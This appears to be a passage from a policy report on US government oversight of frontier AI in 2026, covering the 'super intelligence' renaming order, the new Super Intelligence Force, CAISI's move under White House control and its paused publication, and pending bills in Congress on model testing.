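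She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Publishing them would cost little and reveal no secrets. A bank that gets a model like Mythos a month early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool, while a rival without access has to wait. Both banks should at least know the criteria. The Center for American Progress gives a more political example: one party's national committee gets a model before an election and the other's does not.

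### The renaming and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

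CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. The order does not change anyone's testing powers, but it may make laws harder to write. Developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, and a bill about such systems would now have to specify that it does not cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

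On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Neither article lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as a member.

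Trump told the force to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It reports to him and his chief of staff. He did not announce any power for it to test models, demand access to them or block a release, so its influence will depend mostly on its members, several of whom run powerful agencies. The intelligence director now leads the force, though he did not get the testing centre that Cairncross's office had proposed in the spring.

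### CAISI under White House supervision

Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July, after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, before the worst of the dispute, so Lutnick may have been less opposed to White House involvement than his officials' arguments in May suggest.

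By 8 November CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House and the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is broadly true of its results on American models, but CAISI did publish guidance in the autumn on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

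The new arrangement could improve coordination, since CAISI and the NSA now answer to people who work closely together on AI. But Cairncross's office wanted to put testing under the intelligence director, and Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who ordered the pause. He is also one of the two people Budd had asked to let CAISI publish. A testing agency needs to be able to report that a model is dangerous when the agency's superiors want it released, or that a model is safe when they are in a dispute with its developer. CAISI now has less protection against both kinds of pressure.

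### What Congress could settle

Several proposals in Congress would establish CAISI's role in law or give its work to another body. Jay Obernolte's bill would write the centre into law, so that a later Commerce Secretary could not abolish it without Congress. The law would protect the publication of CAISI's results only if Congress also required CAISI to publish them, with exceptions for results that would help attackers.

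The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership, while Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of compulsory testing. The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address both the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them. It wants any such power to come with disclosure and court review. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covers security testing of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

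These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, so funding may affect CAISI sooner. Trump's 2027 budget request and the House Appropriations Committee's smaller proposal would both increase CAISI's funding. Congress could also attach a condition to the money, such as requiring CAISI to publish a summary of every completed evaluation within 90 days. Such a requirement would do more to restore publication than a larger budget alone.
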